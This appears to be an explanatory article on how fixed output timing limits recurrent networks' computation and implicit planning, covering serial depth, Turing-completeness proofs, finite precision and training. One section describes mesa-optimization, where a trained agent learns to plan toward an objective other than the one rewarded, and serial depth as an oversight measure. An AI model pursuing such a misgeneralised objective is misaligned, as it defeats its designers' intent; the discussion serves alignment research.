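# Recurrent neural networks and implicit planning: how fixed output timing in training limits their computation

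## What recurrence, output timing and implicit planning mean

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it repeatedly using the same weights, which are the settings that training adjusts. Most RNNs take in a sequence, such as the words of a text or the frames of a game, and update once for each element. An RNN can also keep updating when no new input arrives, and each extra update is a further step of calculation on what the hidden state already holds. In principle, an RNN could therefore use many updates on a hard problem and few on an easy one. But the people who train it usually decide in advance how many updates come before the answer, so the network can learn only procedures that finish within that number.

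Planning is a natural place to look for the effects of that limit, because it takes several steps of computation. A maze solver, for example, generally has to work out what follows from a move before it can judge the move, and then do the same for the moves after it. The questions are whether a network can learn to do this in its hidden state without a built-in planner, and whether this depends on how much time it has before it must answer.

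### The loop and its three clocks

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, writes the standard RNN as two equations:

$$s_t = S(s_{t-1}, W_x x_t)$$

$$y_t = W_y s_t + b_y$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are tables of weights, $b_y$ is a constant, and $S$ is the learned function that turns the old state and the new input into the new state. Written out for three steps, the loop becomes a chain:

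$$s_3 = S(S(S(s_0, W_x x_1), W_x x_2), W_x x_3)$$

The same $S$ appears three times, so a longer chain needs no new weights. The input $x_1$ can affect the output $y_3$ only through $s_1$ and $s_2$. The hidden state is the network's only working memory, so any information those states don't preserve is lost.

In these equations, $t$ indexes the inputs, the updates of the hidden state, and the times at which someone reads the output. The mathematics doesn't require these to coincide. A network that reads a whole sentence before classifying it has one update per word but only one output. An experimenter can also pad the input with blanks, so that the network keeps updating without new information. Below, a tick means one update of the hidden state, whether or not the network receives an input or produces an output.

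Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, set the clocks apart in this way for a game-playing agent. For each environment step, in which the agent sees the game and makes one move, the network runs $N$ ticks on the same encoded observation $i_t$:

$$s_t = f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1}, i_t) \dots, i_t), i_t) \quad (N \text{ times})$$

With $N = 3$, the network's state updates three times, or three ticks, for each step of the game. Fixed output timing means that the move is due after the third tick, whether the position is easy or desperate. With variable computation, the number of ticks can differ from input to input. Graves proposed doing this with an extra output that signals when to stop.

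One of Graves's test problems shows how much the timing of inputs and outputs matters. The task is to tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. If the digits arrive one at a time, an RNN needs only an internal switch that flips each time it reads a 1. If all the digits arrive together and the answer is due after a single update, the recurrent connection is never used, and the RNN is in effect a feedforward network (one without a loop) with a single hidden layer.

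### Serial depth

Ticks add serial depth, which is the number of operations that must run one after another between input and output. A thousand additions done in parallel add one step, while ten additions that each need the previous result add ten. *Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes the depth that comes from stacking layers from the depth that comes from running through time. It points out that calling a stacked RNN "deep" and a simple one "shallow" takes only the layers into account, since the two are equally deep through time.

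To define one operation, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use an approach from complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require. They break a network's calculation into gates, each of which either combines two numbers (by adding or multiplying them, say) or applies a simple function to one. The depth of the resulting circuit is its longest path from input to output. The depth of the network is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a giant table of precomputed answers, which would be shallow and make the measure useless.

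The worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth (a multiplication, then the unit's own function). The second adds 4, because each unit multiplies, adds up four numbers in two rounds of pairs, and applies its function. The output adds 3, so the total depth is 9 for every input. If the second hidden layer feeds back into itself for $k$ ticks, the total is $5 + 4k$, which is 9 for one tick and 45 for ten, with the same 24 weights. These figures are upper bounds, since a better-designed circuit might be shallower.

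A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, has no loop within the calculation of a single token (a word or piece of a word). For Google's Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the depth of that calculation, meaning its longest chain of sequential operations, at $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only eight operations to the bound. In a network with recurrent layers, the depth can grow in proportion to $T$.

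A loop also reduces how much a network must learn. NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe in *Searching for Search* that if a procedure needs the same subroutine many times, such as one that evaluates a position, a network whose layers have separate weights must learn a new copy for each use. An RNN can learn the subroutine once and reuse it.

Only some problems benefit from depth. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that some problems, including sequential decision-making, are inherently serial, meaning that parallel work cannot efficiently replace a chain of dependent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a related result from 1987 that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions one after another. These results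 concern whole classes of problems as they grow large. A particular small maze may need very little depth, and a network may not use all the depth it has.

### Plans and search, in one maze

A plan is a sequence of future actions that an agent represents before taking them. Search is one way to arrive at a plan, but a network can also have a plan without searching for it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (a box-pushing puzzle), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

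Suppose three networks all turn left at the only fork in a maze. The left branch bends away from the exit at first but reaches it after nine moves. The right branch heads straight toward the exit but ends at a wall after five moves.

One of them was trained on this maze many times and learned the rule "at this fork, go left". It can choose the turn in a single tick, and its hidden state contains no route.

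Another network holds only one route at a time and corrects it. After the first tick, its state holds a route to the right, because the exit is in that direction. Over the next few ticks, the wall at the end of that corridor affects how the network represents the squares before it, and the left-hand route replaces the right-hand one.

The last network represents both routes and a value for how good each one is, and it takes the route with the better value.

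An observer who sees only the nine moves cannot tell these networks apart. Moving the wall from the right branch to the left identifies the network that memorised a rule, because it still turns left. The other two may both adapt if they get enough ticks, so a researcher has to look inside them for competing routes and their values. Even then the distinction is not sharp, because a network that changes its route after calculating that the altered version scores better has also compared two plans, one after the other. NicholasKees and janus note that people disagree, largely for this reason, about whether natural selection and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn) count as search. They add that a solver may search over something other than routes, such as the bottlenecks that every route must pass, and a researcher who looks only for routes would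 miss this.

Implicit planning, as the term is used here, means forming and improving a plan in the hidden state by a procedure that the network learned and that nobody built in. The route-correcting network and the route-comparing network both do it; only the latter clearly searches. Other authors draw the line elsewhere. For Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, an implicit planner is a network whose designers have given it the structure of a planning algorithm. Theirs imitates value iteration, which repeatedly resets the value of each state to the best that any action offers there:

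$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_a \left( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_t(s') \right)$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $P$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Deac and colleagues train one module in advance to carry out this update and then freeze it, so if their network plans, that doesn't show that training produces planning unaided. Guez and colleagues use "implicit" both for such designs and for the planning they hypothesize can appear without them. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning implicit whenever the plan is in a model's hidden activations and not in its output, as when a language model selects a rhyme before it writes the line. Planning in this sense doesn't require a loop or improvement from tick to tick.

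Taufeeque and colleagues set two conditions for establishing that a network has a plan. A simple statistical model, called a probe, must be able to predict the future actions from the hidden state, and changing the hidden state must change the actions to match. The second condition is needed because a probe may detect something that only correlates with the plan. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for the safety of a chess king, which might instead detect the number of pieces on the board.

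### Why the question arose in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The field's interest in learned search goes back largely to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer and not by the cap. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network also searches, there are two optimizers, and the paper calls the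 inner one a mesa-optimizer.

The worry is that an agent may learn to plan toward a different objective from the one its designers reward. Suppose they reward it for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things will earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may plan a competent route to the furniture.

Why would training produce a searcher and not a set of rules? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let training have a total effort $P$ to spend, let $N$ be the number of situations that each need a different policy, and let $f(x)$ be the cost of producing a network that can do an amount $x$ of search when it runs. Effort spent on ready-made rules has to be shared among all the situations, while search serves whichever one comes up, so the best choice is

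$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where one more unit of search takes $N$ units of training effort. Training therefore favors rules when there is one maze and search when there are a million. The model is crude, as its inventors say, but it shows why output timing matters. A network can do only so much search before its answer is due, so a fixed number of ticks caps $x$ however large $N$ becomes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that requiring all computation to end with the output implicitly penalizes slow procedures, and that an RNN softens the penalty because it can carry intermediate results forward.

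That was conjecture, and for some years there was little to test it on. FAR AI's *Pacing outside the box* gives the lack of a clear example as one reason for the shortage of experiments, and offers an RNN that plays Sokoban as one. Researchers also disagree about what such experiments should look for. Guez and colleagues prefer to define planning by behaviour, and ask whether anyone should refuse to call it planning when a network copies a planner almost perfectly. Their point is fair for predicting the next move, but it is not enough for the red furniture example, where it matters which objective steers the choice once conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

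Serial depth now also has a practical use in oversight. When a language model reasons in written words, people can check what it writes. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how many operations their models can run in sequence between one readable point and the next.

### Three claims and their tests

The idea that fixed output timing holds back planning contains three separate claims.

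An RNN's loop can support long computation. Proofs that additional ticks let an RNN compute more would support this claim, as would trained networks that solve harder problems when they run for longer than they did in training. A hidden state that fills up or drifts, so that later ticks corrupt the results of earlier ones, would count against it. The claim could also be true of the architecture but false of every network that training produces.

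Training normally fixes when a recurrent network must produce its output. Graves wrote in 2016 that the experimenter still had to set the amount of computation in advance. If methods that let it vary are now common, that would count against the claim today. A game-playing agent carries its hidden state from one move to the next, so even if it gets only three ticks per move, it can work on a plan over several moves. If it can make a few idle moves without hurting its position, it has more ticks to plan with.

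Internal search can arise in a recurrent network when its output time is not fixed. Better scores with more ticks are weak evidence for this, because they have other possible explanations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one for such an agent, which is that behaviour that looks like planning may come from complex learned heuristics. The network might also use the extra ticks to correct a single plan. Good evidence would come from two networks that differ only in timing, if only the one with free timing represented competing plans and their values, and changing a value changed which plan it chose. Finding search in a network with fixed timing would show that free timing is unnecessary. The claim would also be much weaker if networks with free timing repeatedly used their extra ticks for something other than search.

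## What theory says a recurrent network can compute

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that an RNN of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a control unit with a finite number of states, which moves a head along an unlimited tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Any program has an equivalent Turing machine, so an RNN can in principle run any search algorithm, however many steps the search takes. But the proof assumes unlimited precision and unlimited time, which no trained network has. Much of the later theory is about what RNNs can compute without one or both.

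### A Turing machine in the hidden state

A Turing machine's tape is unbounded, but a recurrent network's hidden state is a fixed-length list of numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag fit the tape into the hidden state by encoding it in the digits of those numbers.

They begin by splitting the tape at the head into two stacks, which are piles of symbols where only the top one is accessible. The left stack holds everything to the left of the head, with the nearest symbol on top. The right stack holds the symbol under the head, followed by everything to its right. Suppose the tape reads 0 1 1 0 and the head is on the third symbol. Both stacks then read 1 0 from the top down. To write a 0 and step right, the machine pops the 1 off the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left one, which leaves 0 1 0 on the left and 0 on the right. Every movement of the head transfers a symbol between the stacks, so two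 stacks can do everything the tape did. One stack would not be enough, because the machine would have to discard the upper symbols to reach the lower ones.

Each stack then becomes a single fraction $q$, written in base 4. The symbol 0 becomes the digit 1, the symbol 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is zero. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point. Three simple formulas operate the stack:

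$$\text{push 0: } \frac{q}{4} + \frac{1}{4} \qquad \text{push 1: } \frac{q}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \qquad \text{pop: } 4q - 2 \cdot \text{top} - 1$$

Dividing by 4 moves every digit down one place and makes room for a new one. Starting from an empty stack, pushing 0 gives 0.25. Pushing 1 next gives 0.0625 + 0.75 = 0.8125. Popping the 1 gives 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 0.25, the value before 1 was pushed.

The network must also read the top symbol. Each unit in the construction applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The top symbol is $\sigma(4q - 2)$. For 0.8125 this is $\sigma(1.25) = 1$, and for 0.25 it is $\sigma(-1) = 0$. This works because the code never uses the digits 0 and 2 for a symbol. A stack with 0 on top always lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and a stack with 1 on top is always at least 0.75, which leaves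 a gap of a quarter. In ordinary binary the two ranges would come arbitrarily close together, and such a simple reading would fail.

The control unit also has to select among these operations, and the proof does this by inhibition. If $q$ is the result of an operation and $c$ is a control signal of 0 or 1, then $\sigma(q + c - 1)$ equals $q$ when $c$ is 1 and zero when $c$ is 0. The network can therefore select a result without multiplying it by $c$. This refuted a conjecture by Pollack, who had built an earlier universal network and thought that its units needed to multiply their inputs.

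The network takes four ticks to simulate one step of the Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag needed 1,058 units to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program given to it as input. They call this figure very conservative. Their earlier proof, *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used a unary code, in which a number's length is proportional to its size, and the simulation was exponentially slower than the Turing machine.

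The timing of the output matters as much here as the encoding. If the Turing machine takes $T(w)$ steps on input $w$, the network answers after about $4T(w)$ ticks, plus a term proportional to the length of $w$. A separate unit, the "validation node", signals when the output is ready, and it never signals if the machine never halts on $w$. The network therefore uses variable computation, with a kind of halting unit, and the theorem would fail without it. Siegelmann and Sontag note that no general procedure can determine whether a given unit will ever take the value 0, since such a procedure would solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops). For the same reason, no computable rule could set a deadline in advance that was late enough for every input on which the universal network eventually answers.

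### What the proof assumes

The proof puts no limit on the number of ticks. Merrill (2021) points out in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that "linear time" here means linear in the running time of the simulated machine, not in the length of the input, so a ten-symbol input may need a billion ticks. In practice, RNNs usually work in real time, with one update, or some fixed number of updates, for each symbol that arrives.

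The precision is unlimited too. Each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits of the fraction, so the number needs more digits as the stack grows. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, calculate that an ordinary 32-bit number has room for only about 15 pushes of a 0.

An RNN's memory can also be stored outside the digits of its hidden state. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) cites proofs that RNNs with bounded precision become Turing complete (able to simulate any Turing machine) when they control a stack or a memory module that can grow. An ordinary RNN has neither, and its hidden state does not grow as it works through a long problem.

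### Finite precision and one update per symbol

Theorists usually measure what a network can compute by the languages it recognises. A language is a set of strings, and a network recognises it by answering yes to exactly those strings. The simplest class is the regular languages, which a machine can recognise with a fixed number of memory states however long the string is. The strings in Graves's test problem, those with an odd number of 1s, form a regular language because two states are enough. Strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s do not form a regular language, because the machine has to remember how many *a*'s it has seen, which has no limit.

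Weiss and colleagues examined four kinds of RNN under finite precision and real-time operation. They found that the simple RNN, which passes its state through a squashing function (tanh) at each tick, recognises only regular languages. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept, has the same limit. The long short-term memory (LSTM), another gated design, can also count, as can a simple RNN with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero but does not cap positive ones.

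The difference between the two gated designs comes down to one line in each. The LSTM updates its memory cell $c$, and the GRU its state $h$, as follows:

$$\text{LSTM: } c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t \qquad\qquad \text{GRU: } h_t = z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde{h}_t$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed new values $\tilde{c}_t$ and $\tilde{h}_t$ lie between −1 and 1. When both LSTM gates are 1, a proposed value of 1 raises the cell by 1 and a proposed value of −1 lowers it by 1. The GRU's weights on the old state and the proposed value must add up to 1, so its new state is a weighted average of the two and stays between −1 and 1. At finite precision, that interval can hold only a limited number of distinct counts.

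The result for ReLU networks seems to conflict with *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019), which proves that a one-layer ReLU network with finite precision has the same power as a finite automaton, so it can recognize only regular languages. The apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "finite precision". Weiss and colleagues in effect let a counter grow as large as the input requires. If the count has to fit in a fixed number of bits, no network can count without limit. In practice, a counter still lasts far longer than a stack stored in a fraction. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, compared with those 15 pushes for the stack.

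Weiss and colleagues also tested whether networks learn the counters through training. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to recognise $a^n b^n$ ($n$ *a*'s, then $n$ *b*'s), with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$. The GRU made errors within its training range, accepting strings with one *b* too many once $n$ passed 38. On a test set of 1,000 strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. Plots of the LSTM's internal values show a cell whose value rises during the *a*'s and falls during the *b*'s.

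Even the LSTM's counter drifts, because its gates never open completely. It might add 0.99 for each *a* and subtract 0.98 for each *b*, which would leave it off by one after a hundred of each. Each extra tick adds a little more error, and this limits long computations in a way the theorems don't cover.

Counters cannot replace a stack, which some kinds of search need. Weiss and colleagues prove that no counter machine of this kind can recognise palindromes with a marked centre, such as *abbxbba*. After a machine with ten states and two counters reads 13 symbols, each counter has at most 27 values (from −13 to 13), so the machine has at most 10 × 27² = 7,290 configurations. There are 8,192 strings of 13 *a*'s and *b*'s, so at least two of them leave the machine in the same configuration. The machine must then give both strings the same answer after any continuation, even one that makes only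 one of them a palindrome. With more states or counters, the same failure occurs on longer strings. A maze solver that backs out of dead ends by retracing its steps has the same problem, because it must remember its turns and undo them in reverse order.

### Loops that are not serial

Even with adequate memory, a loop does not always add much serial depth. Many recent language models use linear RNNs, whose state update has the form $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the current input. Two such updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

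$$S_2 = A_2 (A_1 S_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\, S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

When the updates are linear, a computer can combine neighbouring pairs of them at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and reach the end of a million-step sequence in about 20 rounds. A nonlinear function between the updates prevents this. Designers adopted linear updates for speed, but linearity also reduces what the loop can compute.

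*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity classes to compare what linear and nonlinear RNNs can compute and how well they parallelize. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is what a counter needs, one pass of a nonlinear RNN can solve the hardest problems in L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of working memory. If precision grows faster, as a power of the length, it can solve the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Linear RNNs stay in a smaller class that needs only slightly more parallel depth than a transformer. For inputs between 64,000 and a million tokens, that overhead is a factor of about three, compared with 16 to 20 for the known parallel method for nonlinear RNNs with logarithmic precision. The separation between linear and nonlinear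 RNNs depends on the unproved but widely held belief that these classes are different.

Their experiments agree with the theory. Only nonlinear RNNs performed well on graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a path links two points, which is close to route planning. Both nonlinear RNNs and the stronger linear designs learned repeated matrix multiplication, which those linear designs can compute in theory. Transformers and Mamba, a simpler linear network, did not learn it.

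The form of the linear update can matter even for very easy problems. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof that linear RNNs with finite precision cannot tell whether the number of 1s in their input is odd if their updates have only positive eigenvalues. Eigenvalues are the factors by which an update stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions. A linear network can track whether the count is odd by multiplying the state by −1 at each 1, which requires a negative eigenvalue.

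### Unlimited time with finite memory

Now suppose the network has finite precision but no limit on how long it can run before it answers. If its hidden state consists of $b$ bits, it has at most $2^b$ different values. With the input held constant, each value always leads to the same next value, so the hidden state must repeat within $2^b$ ticks. It then cycles through the same values forever, and running the network longer produces no new ones.

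For this reason *Neural Computers* (2026) concludes that no particular RNN with finite precision is Turing complete, since universality requires unbounded memory. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes every deployed RNN language model as a finite-state machine, though an enormous one. A hidden state of only 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ values, far more than a network could visit in any practical run.

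A network also can't put all those values to arbitrary use. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* reports that if a network's units switch between 0 and 1, the number of units it needs to imitate an arbitrary machine with $|Q|$ states grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|Q|}$. Twenty units have more than a million configurations, but imitating an arbitrary million-state machine takes on the order of a thousand units. A single update, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, can't produce every possible pattern of transitions between configurations.

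Extra ticks don't expand the set of languages a recurrent network can recognize, because a finite-state machine that takes extra steps between inputs is still a finite-state machine. But languages are a poor measure of planning because they contain strings of every length. A maze has a definite size, and a measure of planning should reflect whether a network of a given size can solve it in the ticks available. Extra ticks can help with that, within the limits of the network's memory.

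A search with four possible moves at each step and a horizon of ten moves shows how the limits on memory and ticks interact. There are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible plans, and each takes 20 bits to store. Holding them all at once would take about 21 million bits. A hidden state of a thousand 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, enough for 1,600 plans but not their values. The network could instead try one plan at a time and keep only the current plan, the best so far and its score. That fits easily in memory, but it takes more than a million evaluations, one after another. Limited memory therefore favours serial search, which a fixed number of ticks rules out. A network under both limits has to prune heavily, improve a single plan or do without search.

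### What a fixed number of ticks rules out

Under fixed output timing, some failures follow from the network's architecture alone. Suppose a network represents a maze as a grid and updates it with 3×3 convolutions, which recompute each square's values from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information can move one square per convolution. Some networks that play Sokoban have three such layers and run for three ticks before each move, so they apply nine convolutions per move. After nine convolutions, the values at a square depend only on the part of the maze within nine squares of it.

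Suppose two mazes differ only in whether a door is open or shut, and the door is thirty squares along a corridor from a fork. After nine applications, the values at the fork are identical in both mazes, so a network that chooses its turn from those values makes the same choice in both. More training data or better weights won't change this. No square lies within nine squares of both the fork and the door, so no square in between can combine information from the two. A square in the middle could do so after fifteen applications, but information about the door takes thirty to reach the fork.

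A global shortcut, however, can carry a signal such as "a door is shut" across the maze in one application, by averaging some quantity over the whole grid and sending the result to every square. An output layer that reads the entire grid can also combine information from distant squares at the end. But these shortcuts carry a summary that may not show which squares connect to which, so the network may still need to trace a long winding corridor piece by piece.

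### Moving the deadline back

An experimenter can make the output time later and still keep it fixed. Turek, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Stacked and Bidirectional Recurrent Architectures with the Delayed Recurrent Neural Network*, studied a single-layer RNN that gives its answer to each input $d$ ticks after the input arrives. An ordinary single-layer RNN applies only one nonlinear update between the latest input and the output for that step, and the delay adds $d$ more updates.

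They prove that a single-layer RNN with a delay of $k - 1$ ticks and a certain pattern of weights produces the same outputs as a stacked RNN with $k$ layers, so each tick of delay can replace one extra layer. For $k = 3$, the single layer has three groups of units. The input goes only to group 1, group 2 receives from group 1, group 3 receives from group 2, and the output comes only from group 3. Each group also receives its own previous state. An input reaches group 1 on one tick, group 2 on the next and group 3 on the one after, so the outputs match those of a three-layer network but appear two ticks later.

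A delay also takes less computation than inserting extra ticks between all the inputs, because it adds updates only once, at the end, while the extra ticks multiply the running time. With 100 inputs and a delay of five, the network makes 105 updates, while running five ticks for every input takes 500.

A delay gives a recurrent network more information as well as more computation, because the network keeps receiving inputs while it waits. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of thinking time. One experiment trained LSTMs to output a 20-symbol sequence in reverse while still reading it. Without a delay, a network can get only the second half of the output right and must guess the rest, which gives an expected accuracy of 62.5% with four possible symbols. With a delay of 19 ticks, it sees the whole sequence before it starts, and the trained network solved the task. Since the improvement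 came from seeing more of the sequence, it is weak evidence about the effect of extra computation time.

Turek and colleagues' test on missing letters in Wikipedia text better separates the effect of extra computation from that of extra information. They measured error in bits per character, where lower is better. An ordinary one-layer LSTM scored 2.075, and stacking five layers made it slightly worse, at 2.155, so depth alone didn't help. A one-layer bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text from both ends, scored 1.037. A delayed LSTM that saw only five letters ahead scored 0.755. It had less information about what followed than the bidirectional network, so its advantage probably came from the additional processing. A second bidirectional layer brought the error down to 0.677, which also suggests that extra computation helps once the network has the information it needs, though that network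 took about four times as long to run as the delayed ones.

Longer delays eventually stopped helping (the score was 0.706 at eight ticks and 0.709 at ten). Turek and colleagues warn that the network may miss distant connections if the delay is too short, and may forget and need a larger state if it is too long. Someone still has to choose $d$ before the input arrives, and every input gets the same delay. A delayed RNN is therefore a network with a later fixed output time, and the theorem about stacked layers specifies exactly how much the delay adds to what the network can compute.

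### From possible weights to learned weights

All of these possibility proofs work by specifying weights that perform the computation. Training has to reach such weights through small adjustments that reduce the error on examples. Merrill argues that gradient descent is unlikely to find the weights in the Turing machine proof, because they are extremely sensitive to small changes and so lie in narrow valleys of the space of possible weights.

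The stack formulas are sensitive to small errors. Popping multiplies the stored fraction by 4, along with any error in it. An error of 0.0001 becomes 0.0016 after two pops and about 0.41 after six, which is larger than the gap of 0.25 between a stack with 0 on top and a stack with 1 on top. A network that had almost learned the right weights would soon misread its tape, and so would score little better for having come close.

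Merrill describes one way to exclude such fragile solutions, which is to study saturated networks. The theorist scales up all the weights without limit, so that each squashing function becomes a switch between fixed values, and works out what the resulting network can compute. A saturated LSTM can still count, because its counter uses gates that are fully open or fully closed. This is consistent with what Weiss and colleagues found in trained LSTMs. The ReLU networks they studied can count just as well in theory, but are notoriously hard to train because the error signals that adjust their weights tend to grow out of control.

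Proofs that a network cannot compute something are more useful for predicting the results of training than proofs that it can. If nine convolutions cannot carry information across thirty squares, no training run will make them do so. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that any training run will find them.

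## Why training usually fixes when the output is due

Before training starts, someone has to decide which of the network's outputs to compare with the correct answer. In an RNN, that decision also sets how many ticks the network runs before its answer is scored, and the usual training procedure is much simpler when that number is the same for every input.

### One training run

Suppose a network is given a picture of a maze and must output the best first move after running for $N$ ticks. Training begins by unrolling the loop, described as making a copy of the network for every tick (Gruslys, Munos and colleagues, 2016, *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation Through Time*). The copies form a feedforward network with $N$ stages that share the same weights. Each copy passes its hidden state to the next, and the computer stores the internal values of every copy. After copy $N$, a loss function compares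 the output with the correct move and returns a single number, the loss.

The computer then works backward from copy $N$ to copy 1. For each copy, it calculates how a small change in a weight $w$ would affect the loss, and because the copies share that weight, it adds the effects together:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( \frac{\partial s_N}{\partial s_{N-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial s_k} \right) \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial w}$$

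$L$ is the loss and $s_k$ is the hidden state after tick $k$. The last factor is the direct effect of $w$ on tick $k$, and the product in brackets carries that effect forward to the output. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new mazes. If the task has several outputs, such as a label for each frame of a video, each output has its own loss and training adds up the losses.

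The sum ends at $N$, so if the programmer unrolls the network for three ticks, nothing it might have computed on the tenth tick affects the weights.

### Why people choose the number in advance

Most data sets attach each label to a position in the input, such as the letter that comes next in a text or the animal shown in a video frame. In one of Graves's tasks, the network receives between 2 and 15 numbers to sort, and the correct answers start only after the last number arrives. This gives the network longer to work than most tasks do, but the data still determine when each output is due. The data also contain no label for how many ticks a good solution takes, so the network can't learn that number by imitation.

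Gradient descent can't find the right number of ticks directly either. If a weight changes slightly, a network that stopped after seven ticks will usually still stop after seven, and occasionally after eight. The slope of the tick count is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count changes, so it doesn't indicate whether an eighth tick would have helped. Graves worked around this by blending the outputs of successive ticks, using proportions that change smoothly, and treating the number of ticks as a constant when calculating the gradient. He also had to add a ponder cost, because without one the network tends to run for as long as it can. In addition, he set a maximum number of ticks, which was 100 in most experiments. He chose both the ponder cost and the maximum by hand. The maximum is itself a fixed deadline, although his trained networks stopped long before they reached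 it.

Long runs also need a lot of memory, which makes them harder to train on but not impossible. Standard training stores the network's internal values at every tick, so a thousand ticks need about a thousand times the memory of one. The computer could instead store only the inputs and the starting state, and rerun the network from the beginning whenever it needs an earlier state, but a thousand ticks would then take 500,500 updates. Gruslys and colleagues store some states and recalculate the rest, which saves 95% of the memory at a thousand ticks and makes training about a third slower.

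The gradient is a harder problem, because it is multiplied by one factor for every tick between a computation and the output. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient reaches the first tick of a three-tick run at 81% of its original size. In a thirty-tick run it reaches the first tick at 4.7%, so training hardly changes what the network computes there. With factors of 1.1, it would grow almost sixteenfold over the thirty ticks, and longer runs would become unstable. Gated networks such as the LSTM keep the factors closer to 1, but they don't guarantee it.

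Programmers often save memory and time by truncating the backward pass to the last $T$ ticks. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes that this removes every path for assigning credit from a result to a computation more than $T$ ticks earlier, and can make learning myopic. If the sequence is split into separate segments, the gradient also includes less of the future influence of ticks near the end of each segment, as *A Unified Framework of Online Learning Algorithms for Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out. With segments of 20 ticks, the gradient includes the effect of tick 1 on the next 19 ticks, but the effect of tick 20 only on its own output.

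Finally, graphics processors work fastest when they apply the same operation to many inputs at once. If one input in a batch needs more ticks, the others have to wait for it. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) measured this wait in looped models, which are transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Each application of the block is a tick. One of their models could run for up to eight ticks per token and had a halting unit that stopped the average token after 2.8. When the model generated 32 texts together, each step continued until the slowest token was done, which took 4.4 ticks on average. Generation was 1.6 times as fast as with all eight ticks, but it would have been about 2.3 times as fast if every token had run for the average of 2.8.

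### Deadlines in reinforcement learning

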